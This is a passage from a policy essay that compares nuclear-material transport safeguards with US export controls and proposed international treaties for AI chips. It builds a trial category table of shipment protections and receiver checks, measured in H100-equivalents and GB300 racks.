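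A deadline for the first reply would narrow the gap. If each chip had been required to send its first reply within 60 days of delivery, servers delivered by 15 May 2025 would have been overdue by 14 July, weeks before the August audit and five months before the Commerce inspection. The servers would probably have reached China by then, but Super Micro could have stopped further sales to Company-1.

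A buyer might explain a missed reply by claiming that its data centre was still waiting for electricity. This would sometimes be true, so BIS would have to allow extensions or send an inspector. An inspector sent because of a missed reply would have a good reason to switch on some of the servers instead of reading their labels.

A location check can't replace the seals, handover records and trackers used during shipment. Commerce could probably require some of these under the committee's definition of a chip security mechanism, but the audits and inventories in that definition take place at the buyer's approved destination.

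## Proposals to control AI chips as nuclear material is controlled

The Chip Security Act would be an American law for American exports. Some researchers want an agreement between governments instead, and four such proposals appeared between September 2024 and November 2025. They are modeled mainly on IAEA safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both deal with governments that might cheat, so the proposals contain much more about where chips are than about who might steal them in transit.

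### What the four proposals are for

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, measured in total arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

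In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) list ways to check compliance with such an agreement but do not propose a treaty text. They assume that a cheating government might spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material when the receiving country does not comply with IAEA safeguards. Similarly, the countries that make advanced chips would export large quantities only to states that a new international AI agency had found to comply with its rules.

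Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and intend the chip controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

Only the draft agreement seems to have had a new edition since. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it under the same title in conference proceedings in July, and they still concede in the abstract that the political will is missing. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, presents the draft as one example of a possible agreement.

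### Which chips count

The draft agreement applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity (a TPP of 253,184) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, have fast connections to one another or work together on a task.

Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building are exactly at the limit and are not covered, but adding a third makes them a covered cluster. Sometimes a cluster exceeds the memory limit first. Ten H200s have the computing capacity of only ten H100s, but at 141 gigabytes each, their total of 1,410 gigabytes is over the memory limit.

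Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster of this size could therefore complete a small training run, but an illegal one would be impractical. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find, but they accept that the limit might have to come down to 8. The abandoned Diffusion Rule, by comparison, would have let one company buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

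The other three proposals give no number. Belfield covers "state-of-the-art" data-centre chips, which are roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. Scher and Thiergart adopt the American export-control definition of an AI chip. They warn against exempting small sites, because better methods of training across data centres could let sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each work as one. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to "high-end AI chips" without setting a threshold.

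### Who would keep the register

| Proposal | Register | Rules for moving chips |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Each state reports to a new Coalition Technical Body, with updates at least every 90 days | 14 days' notice and prior approval; inspectors may watch |
| Scher and Thiergart | Data-centre operators report to a central regulator | Update to the register; custody documents |
| Belfield | Participating states collect reports from companies | Report of each transfer; later, custody records and random audits |
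| Hendrycks and colleagues | Licensing agencies such as BIS | Licence listing intended transfers; trusted firms may only have to report resales and moves |

Under the draft agreement, the register would list the location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections of the chips in every covered cluster. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared sites. Belfield thinks a first register would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

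Six companies would be a good start but would leave large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's data on 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the remaining 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

### What happens when chips move

Only the draft agreement has a detailed procedure for shipments. Article V requires governments to give notice of "any planned transfer of AI chips, whether domestic or international", at least 14 days ahead. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) must approve the transfer, and inspectors may observe it. If the chips will cross a border, both governments must "coordinate with the CTB on routing, custody, and receipt". While states are gathering their chips into declared sites, the CTB can also demand custody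 records, and inspectors have access to transport hubs. In an emergency, a state can move chips first and report afterwards.

If a company wanted to send 2,000 chips from South Korea to Japan on 15 March, the CTB would have to be notified by 1 March. In this respect the draft is stricter than nuclear law, since no international body has to approve a shipment of plutonium. But Article V does not mention guards, locks, seals or response forces, and it sets no deadline for reporting a missing consignment.

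The rule also has no minimum quantity. Read literally, it applies even to a single chip, although according to the commentary the draft stops short of registering every small sale. The draft would need to resolve this inconsistency, because a body that had to approve every sale, however small, would have less time for large consignments.

Scher and Thiergart want firms to document each transfer and storage of chips and components along the supply chain. They mention seals as a way to reveal tampering with a chip, not to close a crate. They also suggest that inspectors jointly monitor the gates through which chips enter and leave a data centre. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, it let American and Soviet inspectors wait outside each other's former missile factories and weigh the lorries that came out.

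Belfield describes chain of custody as "a paper trail of who has responsibility" for a chip. If someone diverts the chip, the last recorded holder is responsible, which is meant to make every company in the chain more careful. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, that holder would have been Company-1. Blaming it would be fair, but a company acting as a front may have little to lose, and the seller could point to a perfect custody record. Current US law has a similar weakness. According to Avellar and Grunewald, chip and server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the goods. They must, however, ask questions if there are warning signs.

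Hendrycks and colleagues note that states measure nuclear material before and after transit, but their own licensing scheme for chips has no equivalent count. The scheme relies on visits to the buyer, cameras in data centres and chips that can report their location. Like the draft agreement, it would require officials to verify the disposal of broken or obsolete chips, so that an owner could not write them off and secretly sell them.

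None of the four proposals sets graded protection levels for shipments. The draft agreement raises the option of phasing in declarations by size, starting with data centres of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. It would also vary inspections by how likely a site is to do AI work and how secret it is. Belfield refers to five security levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, but these mainly concern the theft of AI models.

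Other proposals have the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals, including both texts Scher co-wrote, into 34 types. Seven of the proposals include a register of chip locations, but none of the 34 types is about guarding chips in transit. They note only that acquiring chips illicitly, for example during transport, gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls. The omission is understandable because the proposals mainly address cheating by governments and chip owners, and owners who cheat would also be hiring the guards.

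### Why the authors think the comparison holds

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are physical objects that officials can count. They are hard to make, and a serious project needs a lot of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that both have civilian and military uses.

Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control because fewer companies make them. Each type of equipment that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on only one to three companies. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and stop production if tracking failed.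 They assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

Chips are much less concentrated once they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few major distributors that supply many small resellers around the world, and consider it infeasible to follow the full paper trail of every chip. Belfield would rely on random audits, reasoning that anyone building a leading data centre needs so many chips that a sample would probably reveal any diversion.

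Hendrycks and colleagues compare the effect of more computing power on an AI model's abilities with the effect of more fissile material on a bomb's yield. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Belfield also sees an advantage in how quickly chips go out of date, because suppliers can put pressure on a country by withholding the next generation, whereas stolen plutonium remains usable for decades.

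### The case against the comparison

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that AI and nuclear technology are too different for non-proliferation to serve as a model. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. Even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, but better AI brings gradual advantages. Above all, they argue, AI has no ingredient that a group of suppliers can reliably withhold. Chinese companies may eventually match today's leading chipmakers, better algorithms get more out of each chip, and finished models can be copied. They would instead build on standard-setting bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

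Their account of nuclear scarcity is too simple. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the industrial capacity to make weapons-usable material is scarce, and several countries acquired that capacity despite export controls. The possibility that China will build its own chip industry therefore does not distinguish chips from nuclear material.

Smuggling is a harder objection to answer. Horowitz and Kahn cite large-scale smuggling as evidence that even tight controls fail. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The smuggling happened under controls with no chip register and few inspectors, so it doesn't show that a stronger system would fail too. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test the checks that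 a later international agreement would need.

Chips are also harder to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that they are not radioactive, so border officials cannot find them with radiation detectors. The difference is smaller for highly enriched uranium, which is only weakly radioactive and easy to shield. Hidden data centres are a bigger problem. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would find them easily, while Scher and Thiergart think they would be too easy to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than 600 times the draft agreement's limit, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

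A more basic difference is that the dangerous quantity of chips keeps shrinking. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends largely on physics, and the main limits in the nuclear table have not changed since 1989. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three, which is less than one chip. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better AI algorithms, which they say is normally a bad idea.

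The NPT is a doubtful political model as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, one of which argues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield expects that China would probably stay outside the new AI agency, and accepts that the agreement could seem as unfair as the NPT does to states without nuclear weapons. The draft agreement needs China as a founding member, but the proposal acknowledges that neither Beijing nor Washington was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

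The draft agreement would also have to work better than the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea did so after leaving it. Scher and colleagues believe the world could not risk even one such failure with superintelligence. Some critics expect countries to stay out of the agreement. MIRI replies that a coalition could still be effective if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

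Hatz answers the critics differently, arguing that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can learn from the reason it would fail. This is a good reason to study nuclear rules one at a time, but it does not show that any particular rule would suit chips. It is also consistent with rejecting the NPT as a model while still borrowing a handover record or a sealed container from INFCIRC/225.

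## What the cases share, where they differ, and a trial category table for AI chips

Nuclear transport rules, American chip rules and the draft superintelligence agreement all set stricter conditions for larger quantities. They differ in how they add up those quantities and in whom they guard against. No American rule now in force has a comparable top tier, so the American column below includes the Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced.

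| | Nuclear material in transport | US chip rules | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Weight of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235 | Mostly TPP | H100-equivalents and memory |
| Method of adding up | Everything on one conveyance | By buyer, data centre or country, sometimes per year | All chips in one place or working together |
| Main threat | Thieves and saboteurs, including dishonest staff | Buyers and middlemen who pass chips on, mainly to China | Governments and companies that train forbidden models |
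| Requirements at the top level | Guards, a control centre and a second authorisation before departure | A licence, security rules for the site and commitments between governments | Only one level: a declared and monitored site, with approval for every transfer |
| Source of assurances | Governments along the route | The buyer and, for the largest amounts, its government | Member governments, to one another |
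| Who checks | Each state on its own territory | BIS and exporters | A joint technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material because they are separate items with serial numbers, so an inventory has none of the measurement error that inspectors face at a plutonium plant. But it is harder to work out which chips to count together. A nuclear shipper only has to know what is on the lorry, while a lorry-load of chips may matter mainly because of what the same buyer received last month.

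The most important difference between the two cases is the main threat. Nuclear transport rules are designed for cases where the receiver and its government want the material to arrive and stay put. A chip buyer may itself plan to move the chips elsewhere, and its government may not mind. A category table for chips therefore has to cover both robbery in transit and diversion by the buyer.

### Deriving an upper threshold

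Nuclear thresholds are set by working back from a dangerous outcome, a bomb, to a quantity of material. The nearest equivalent outcome for chips is training a powerful AI model. Policymakers have often set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above that size, and California's law on frontier AI uses the same figure.

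An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but in a large training run it spends much of its time waiting for data. A reasonable assumption is 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak. The calculation is then:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

2.9 million chip-days ÷ 90 days ≈ 32,000 H100s

The figure of 32,000 H100s depends on the choice of 90 days. Someone willing to wait 180 days would need only 16,000, and training on 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast, would halve that to 8,000. Following the nuclear table would also give a lower figure, because Category I starts at a quarter or a fifth of the amount that inspectors associate with a bomb, and a quarter of 32,000 is 8,000.

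But 10²⁶ operations are no longer enough to train a leading model. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it knew of used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and that the computing used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At the same speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 160,000 H100s for 90 days. The trial table below uses 32,000 H100s, a somewhat arbitrary compromise between these considerations.

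### Converting the threshold to racks

Few new chips are shipped individually. Nvidia sells the GB300 mainly in racks of 72 chips, and TrendForce expects in *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* (2026) that these racks will lead the company's shipments this year.

Nvidia lists the rack's 16-bit speed as 360 petaflops, or 360 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That figure includes the extra speed from skipping zeros, as the server vendor SuperX's *NVIDIA GB300* indicates for the single chip. Without it, the rack's speed is 180 petaflops, or 2.5 per chip. A comparison with Nvidia's next-generation chip, Rubin, also gives about 2.5. Nvidia lists Rubin at 4 petaflops without skipping zeros, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculates is about 1.6 times the speed of the GB200, the GB300's predecessor. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 has the same 16-bit speed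 as the GB200.

Dividing 180 petaflops by the H100's 0.989 gives 182 H100-equivalents per rack. The upper threshold of 32,000 is therefore 176 racks.

A single rack has more than 11 times the draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and Scher and colleagues list the GB200 rack as an example of a covered cluster. Seven loose GB300 chips would exceed the limit on computing capacity, and five would exceed the limit on memory. A threshold of 16 separates hobbyists from businesses but doesn't distinguish small business orders from very large ones.

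### Trial categories

The categories below are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. Category I starts at 32,000 H100-equivalents. Category II starts at a tenth of that, which is enough to perform 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. Category III starts just above 16 H100-equivalents, as in the draft agreement. Smaller amounts need only ordinary commercial care.

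Each consignment gets two categories, based on the same thresholds. The load category depends on all the chips in one vehicle, aircraft, ship or convoy, and sets the protection against theft. The receiver category depends on all the chips delivered to the receiver in the past three years plus those it has on order, and sets the checks against diversion. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years, so a one-year total would leave out many chips still running.

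| Category | H100-equivalents | GB300 racks | Protection on the way, by load | Checks on the receiver, by three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | More than 16 but less than 3,200 | 1 to 17 | Locked and sealed vehicle; notice to the receiver; serial numbers recorded at each handover; missing chips reported within a day | Named owner and final site; confirmation of arrival; proof of location within 60 days of delivery |
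| II adds | 3,200 or more but less than 32,000 | 18 to 175 | Security plan; live tracking; continuous surveillance; two-way communication with the crew; no shared vehicle | The receiving government's written promise to admit inspectors; inspectors switch on a random sample |
| I adds | 32,000 or more | 176 or more | Escorts; control centre; response forces arranged along the route | Agreement between governments; separate authorisation for each consignment; an independent inspector opens the seals and watches installation |

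Most of the transport column comes from INFCIRC/225. The serial numbers replace a nuclear receiver's check of the contents. The one-day limit for reporting is much stricter than the Diffusion Rule's 30 days, but a receiver who knows the delivery date should notice within a day that a shipment hasn't come. The assurances and separate authorisations in the receiver column come from the nuclear rules, but here they control what happens after delivery.

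The trial table leaves out some Category I measures for nuclear material, such as attack-resistant vehicles and routine armed guards. The volume of shipments is one reason to keep requirements light at the lower levels. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Latest AI GPU Systems Expected To Grow Shipments By 300%* reported a 2025 brokerage forecast of up to 60,000 GB200 and GB300 racks in 2026. A rack weighs roughly 1.4 tonnes, so a lorry might carry a dozen. That would make 5,000 lorry loads, or about 14 a day, not counting transfers to and from aircraft. TrendForce expects shipments of these racks to grow by more than half in 2027.

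Other companies' chips add to these shipments. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own accelerators in the third quarter of 2026. They had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, more than 60 times the Category I threshold. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States, but many of those chips cross a border to get there, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

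The other reason is that owners already have a strong motive to prevent robbery. TrendForce's forecast for 2027 implies that this year's racks are worth about $226 billion in total. If there are 60,000 of them, each is worth about $3.8 million and a lorry-load about $45 million. The seller or its insurer would probably pay for tracking and a locked vehicle even if no rule required them. Public rules are more useful for requiring checks on the receiver, which a seller has less commercial reason to make.

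### Three sample consignments

| Consignment | Load, in H100-equivalents | Load category | Receiver's total | Receiver category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three eight-chip H100 servers for a university that has no others | 24 | III | 24 | III |
| Ten GB300 racks on a lorry, for a cloud company that has already received 170 | 1,820 | III | 32,760 | I |
| 60 Vera Rubin racks on a cargo aircraft, part of a 27,500-chip order | 17,470 | II | 111,200 | I |

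The university would have little to do. The carrier would lock and seal the van, staff would check 24 serial numbers on arrival, and within 60 days the university would show that the chips are where it said they would be.

The ten racks travel under the same transport rules as the university's servers, since robbers who took the lorry would get only ten racks. But the delivery raises the cloud company's total to 180 racks, so the exporting government must authorise it separately, and an independent inspector must be present when the company opens it. Under the nuclear method, which is based only on what the conveyance carries, this delivery would not have stood out.

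The third consignment is based on a real project, but the route and the size of the load are invented. Nvidia is working with a company called Noetra on a Japanese data centre with 27,500 Rubin chips, or about 382 racks of 72. Because the whole order counts from the start, the receiver would be in Category I before the first aircraft took off. Japan is a close American ally and Noetra's project has government backing, so an agreement between the two governments should be easy to reach. One agreement could cover all the flights.

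### Small loads that add up

If a lorry took a dozen GB300 racks to the same buyer every weekday, each load would hold about 2,200 H100-equivalents, which puts it in Category III. After three weeks the buyer would have 180 racks, enough for Category I. The nuclear table has the same weakness, but it matters less there because Category II shipments of plutonium are rare and a regulator knows about each one. Chips normally arrive in instalments, so a table that considers each load separately would almost never put anything in Category I.

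Adding up by receiver has its own loophole. Eleven front companies could each take 17 racks and stay in Category III, although together they would have 187. The Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance for each buyer had the same problem. A regulator can treat companies with the same owner, or data centres that share work, as one receiver. To trace ownership, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters use specialised software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. This can screen buyers before a sale but can't show what happens afterwards, and a determined smuggler can find owners with no recorded links. A limit on each receiver would still force smugglers to set up more companies, and each one could make a mistake or attract an informer.

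The seller may also not know who the final receiver is. As Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, a chip can pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each transaction is an opportunity for smuggling. If each company reported only its own customer, the totals would stop at the reseller. The running total has to follow the chip to the site where it will operate, which requires a central register of serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend one for BIS, partly because officials could compare companies' reports to look for patterns of diversion, but they doubt that every country would cooperate.

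Replacement chips are a smaller problem. A study that Avellar and Grunewald cite found that a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s each year. At that rate, a site with 32,000 H100s would receive about 144 replacements a year. The register should subtract broken chips only after somebody has confirmed their return or destruction, because otherwise someone could easily hide diverted chips by reporting them as broken.

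### Thresholds that go out of date

A kilogram of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb maker in 2036 as it is today, but the computing power of a rack of chips changes with every generation. Even the conversion to H100-equivalents is becoming ambiguous. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases it on 8-bit speed and notes that the choice rarely matters, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed. Rubin is an exception. According to SemiAnalysis, it is about 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 on 8-bit numbers but only 1.6 times as fast on 16-bit numbers. The table below gives the H100-equivalents in a rack under three measures, with the number of racks needed to reach Category I in brackets.

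| Rack of 72 chips | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 182 (176 racks) | 182 (176 racks) | 273 (118 racks) |
| Vera Rubin | 291 (110 racks) | 637 (51 racks) | 637 (51 racks) |

The aircraft with 60 Rubin racks is therefore in Category II by 16-bit speed and Category I by 8-bit speed. A real table would work better if it used the highest TPP, as US export controls already do. Manufacturers could not then keep a chip in a low category by making it fast mainly on shorter numbers, and exporters already have to calculate the figure. This would somewhat overstate the GB300's performance, because its highest TPP comes from 4-bit numbers, on which it is unusually fast. Overstating performance seems acceptable when the result is an escort or an extra inspection.

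Better algorithms are a deeper problem. If the number of operations needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, then what takes 32,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 10,700 in a year, 1,200 in three years and 130 in five, which is less than one GB300 rack. Every commercial order would then be in Category I, so the table would no longer distinguish between them.

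However, the leading companies' facilities are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a threshold fixed at the same fraction of the largest data centre's capacity would rise about 35-fold in three years, to 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

| Purpose of the table | Threshold today | Threshold in three years |
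|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed level of AI ability out of the wrong hands | 32,000 | About 1,200 |
| Stop a rival from catching up with the largest data centres | 32,000 | About 1.1 million |

The two answers differ by a factor of almost 1,000, so governments would have to agree on the purpose before agreeing on a number. The United States would probably care about both purposes, while a country with no leading AI company might care only about dangerous abilities. Nuclear negotiators never had this problem, because a bomb made from stolen plutonium is dangerous however many warheads other countries have.

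Regular revision can deal with the ambiguity about chip speeds and, for a few years, with improvements in algorithms. Only a treaty amendment can change the nuclear table, but a chip treaty could set the categories and leave the numbers to an annex that a technical body reviews every year. In urgent cases, the draft agreement would let the head of its technical body change the size of a covered cluster immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Shippers would need a simple transitional rule, such as applying the threshold in force on the day of departure.

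Revising the table won't help if dangerous models eventually need only a handful of chips, because guarding large shipments would no longer prevent anyone from building such a model. This is a reason not to rely on the table permanently, but it applies to every control based on the quantity of chips, including those the United States now enforces.

### When the receiver is the danger

A government normally wants to prevent the theft of nuclear material, but it may have no such motive to prevent chip diversion. The smugglers may run a profitable business in its country without breaking local law, and any harm from the chips will probably occur elsewhere. In that case, a nuclear-style assurance, in which the receiving state promises to guard the goods, would be of little use.

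It would be more useful for the receiving government to promise to let someone else check. In the trial table, it promises at Category II to admit inspectors, and at Category I an independent inspector opens the seals. A government that is merely indifferent could easily agree to this, and a refusal would at least give the exporting state a reason to withhold the licence.

The alleged Super Micro scheme is a good test of the table. Company-1's $2.5 billion could have bought roughly 67,000 chips. If each counts as one H100, Company-1 would have entered Category II after spending $120 million and Category I after $1.2 billion. Inspectors would have switched on a random sample of its servers once it reached Category II, when more than 95% of the purchases were still to come. If Company-1 had already sent most of its servers to China, the sample should have revealed it, because a replica doesn't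 start even if it has a genuine label.

That result depends on honest inspectors and access. The conspirators might have tried harder to deceive a stricter system, or spread the orders among several companies. But Company-1 allegedly received very large amounts under one name for two years, and officials could have seen that from a running total without a tip-off.

The trial table fails if the receiving government is the adversary. Scher and Thiergart focus on this case, in which a well-funded state tries to evade an agreement it has signed. Such a state could admit inspectors to one site and move chips to another, or seize them. Safeguards inspections deal with that danger for nuclear material. A supplier with no comparable system for chips can only refuse the export or limit it to an amount whose loss it could tolerate.

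### Finding and disabling stolen chips

AI chips emit no radiation for a border guard to detect, and a crate of AI servers looks much like a crate of ordinary servers. Once the chips leave the recorded route, nobody can search for them from a distance until someone switches them on.

But a chip, unlike plutonium, can carry its own identity. If the shipper records each serial number at departure, police who later find a server in a warehouse can tell which consignment it came from and who last signed for it. Labels are easy to move, so for large consignments the register should also include the cryptographic identity inside the chip. After installation, the chip can use that identity to answer a location check. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia's version of this check is due first on its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300.

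The secret key is the weak point because, as Scher and Thiergart warn, anyone who extracts it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Feldgoise and colleagues at CSET judged location methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods, including satellite positioning and video inspections, were not secure enough. Relying on the chip's response alone would be unwise for Category I, so the trial table keeps an inspector at that level.

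The draft agreement lists remote disabling among the methods for monitoring chips at declared sites. The United States and China could use it there if they could not verify compliance. Foreign buyers have good reasons to object. A hospital or a bank could lose its computers over a diplomatic quarrel, and a hacker who gained control of the system could switch off whole data centres.

A lock that works only during delivery would be easier to accept, because nobody could switch the chips off afterwards. The chips would leave the factory inactive, and the manufacturer would release an activation code after the receiver, or at Category I the inspector, confirmed their arrival. Thieves who robbed the lorry would have hardware they couldn't use or easily sell. The lock wouldn't stop a receiver from activating the chips honestly and diverting them a month later, so the location checks would still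 be necessary. It also depends on hardware that a skilled laboratory can't bypass, and a state might well have such a laboratory. Against ordinary thieves, the lock would probably be more effective and much cheaper than an armed escort.

### Power and time

Stolen chips do no harm until someone installs and runs them. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a thief would have to install 176 GB300 racks, connect them with fast cables, cool them with liquid and run them continuously. SemiAnalysis estimated that a GB200 rack draws about 124 kilowatts. At that rate, 176 racks would need about 22 megawatts, and GB300 racks use more. A new site of that size would exceed the roughly 10 megawatts above which satellites can reliably detect data centres.

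Even lawful owners take time to bring chips into service. Epoch AI assumes a delay of about three months between sale and operation when it estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. A thief who worked as quickly would finish a 90-day training run about six months after the theft. One could therefore argue that transport security hardly matters, because the authorities would have half a year to find the chips.

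The delay is a good reason to spend less on guarding chips than on guarding plutonium, and more on prompt reporting. If a carrier reports a missing load within a day, customs officers can look for it while it is still in a port or warehouse.

The argument is weaker once the chips have crossed into a country that won't return them. Six months is then no help, because officials may know exactly where the chips are and still be unable to reach them. The buyer may also have a data centre with spare power and cooling, where new racks would not stand out in satellite images and could be running within days. Training a large model from scratch is also the slowest use of stolen chips. Running an existing model for cyberattacks or surveillance takes far fewer chips and can begin with the first rack.
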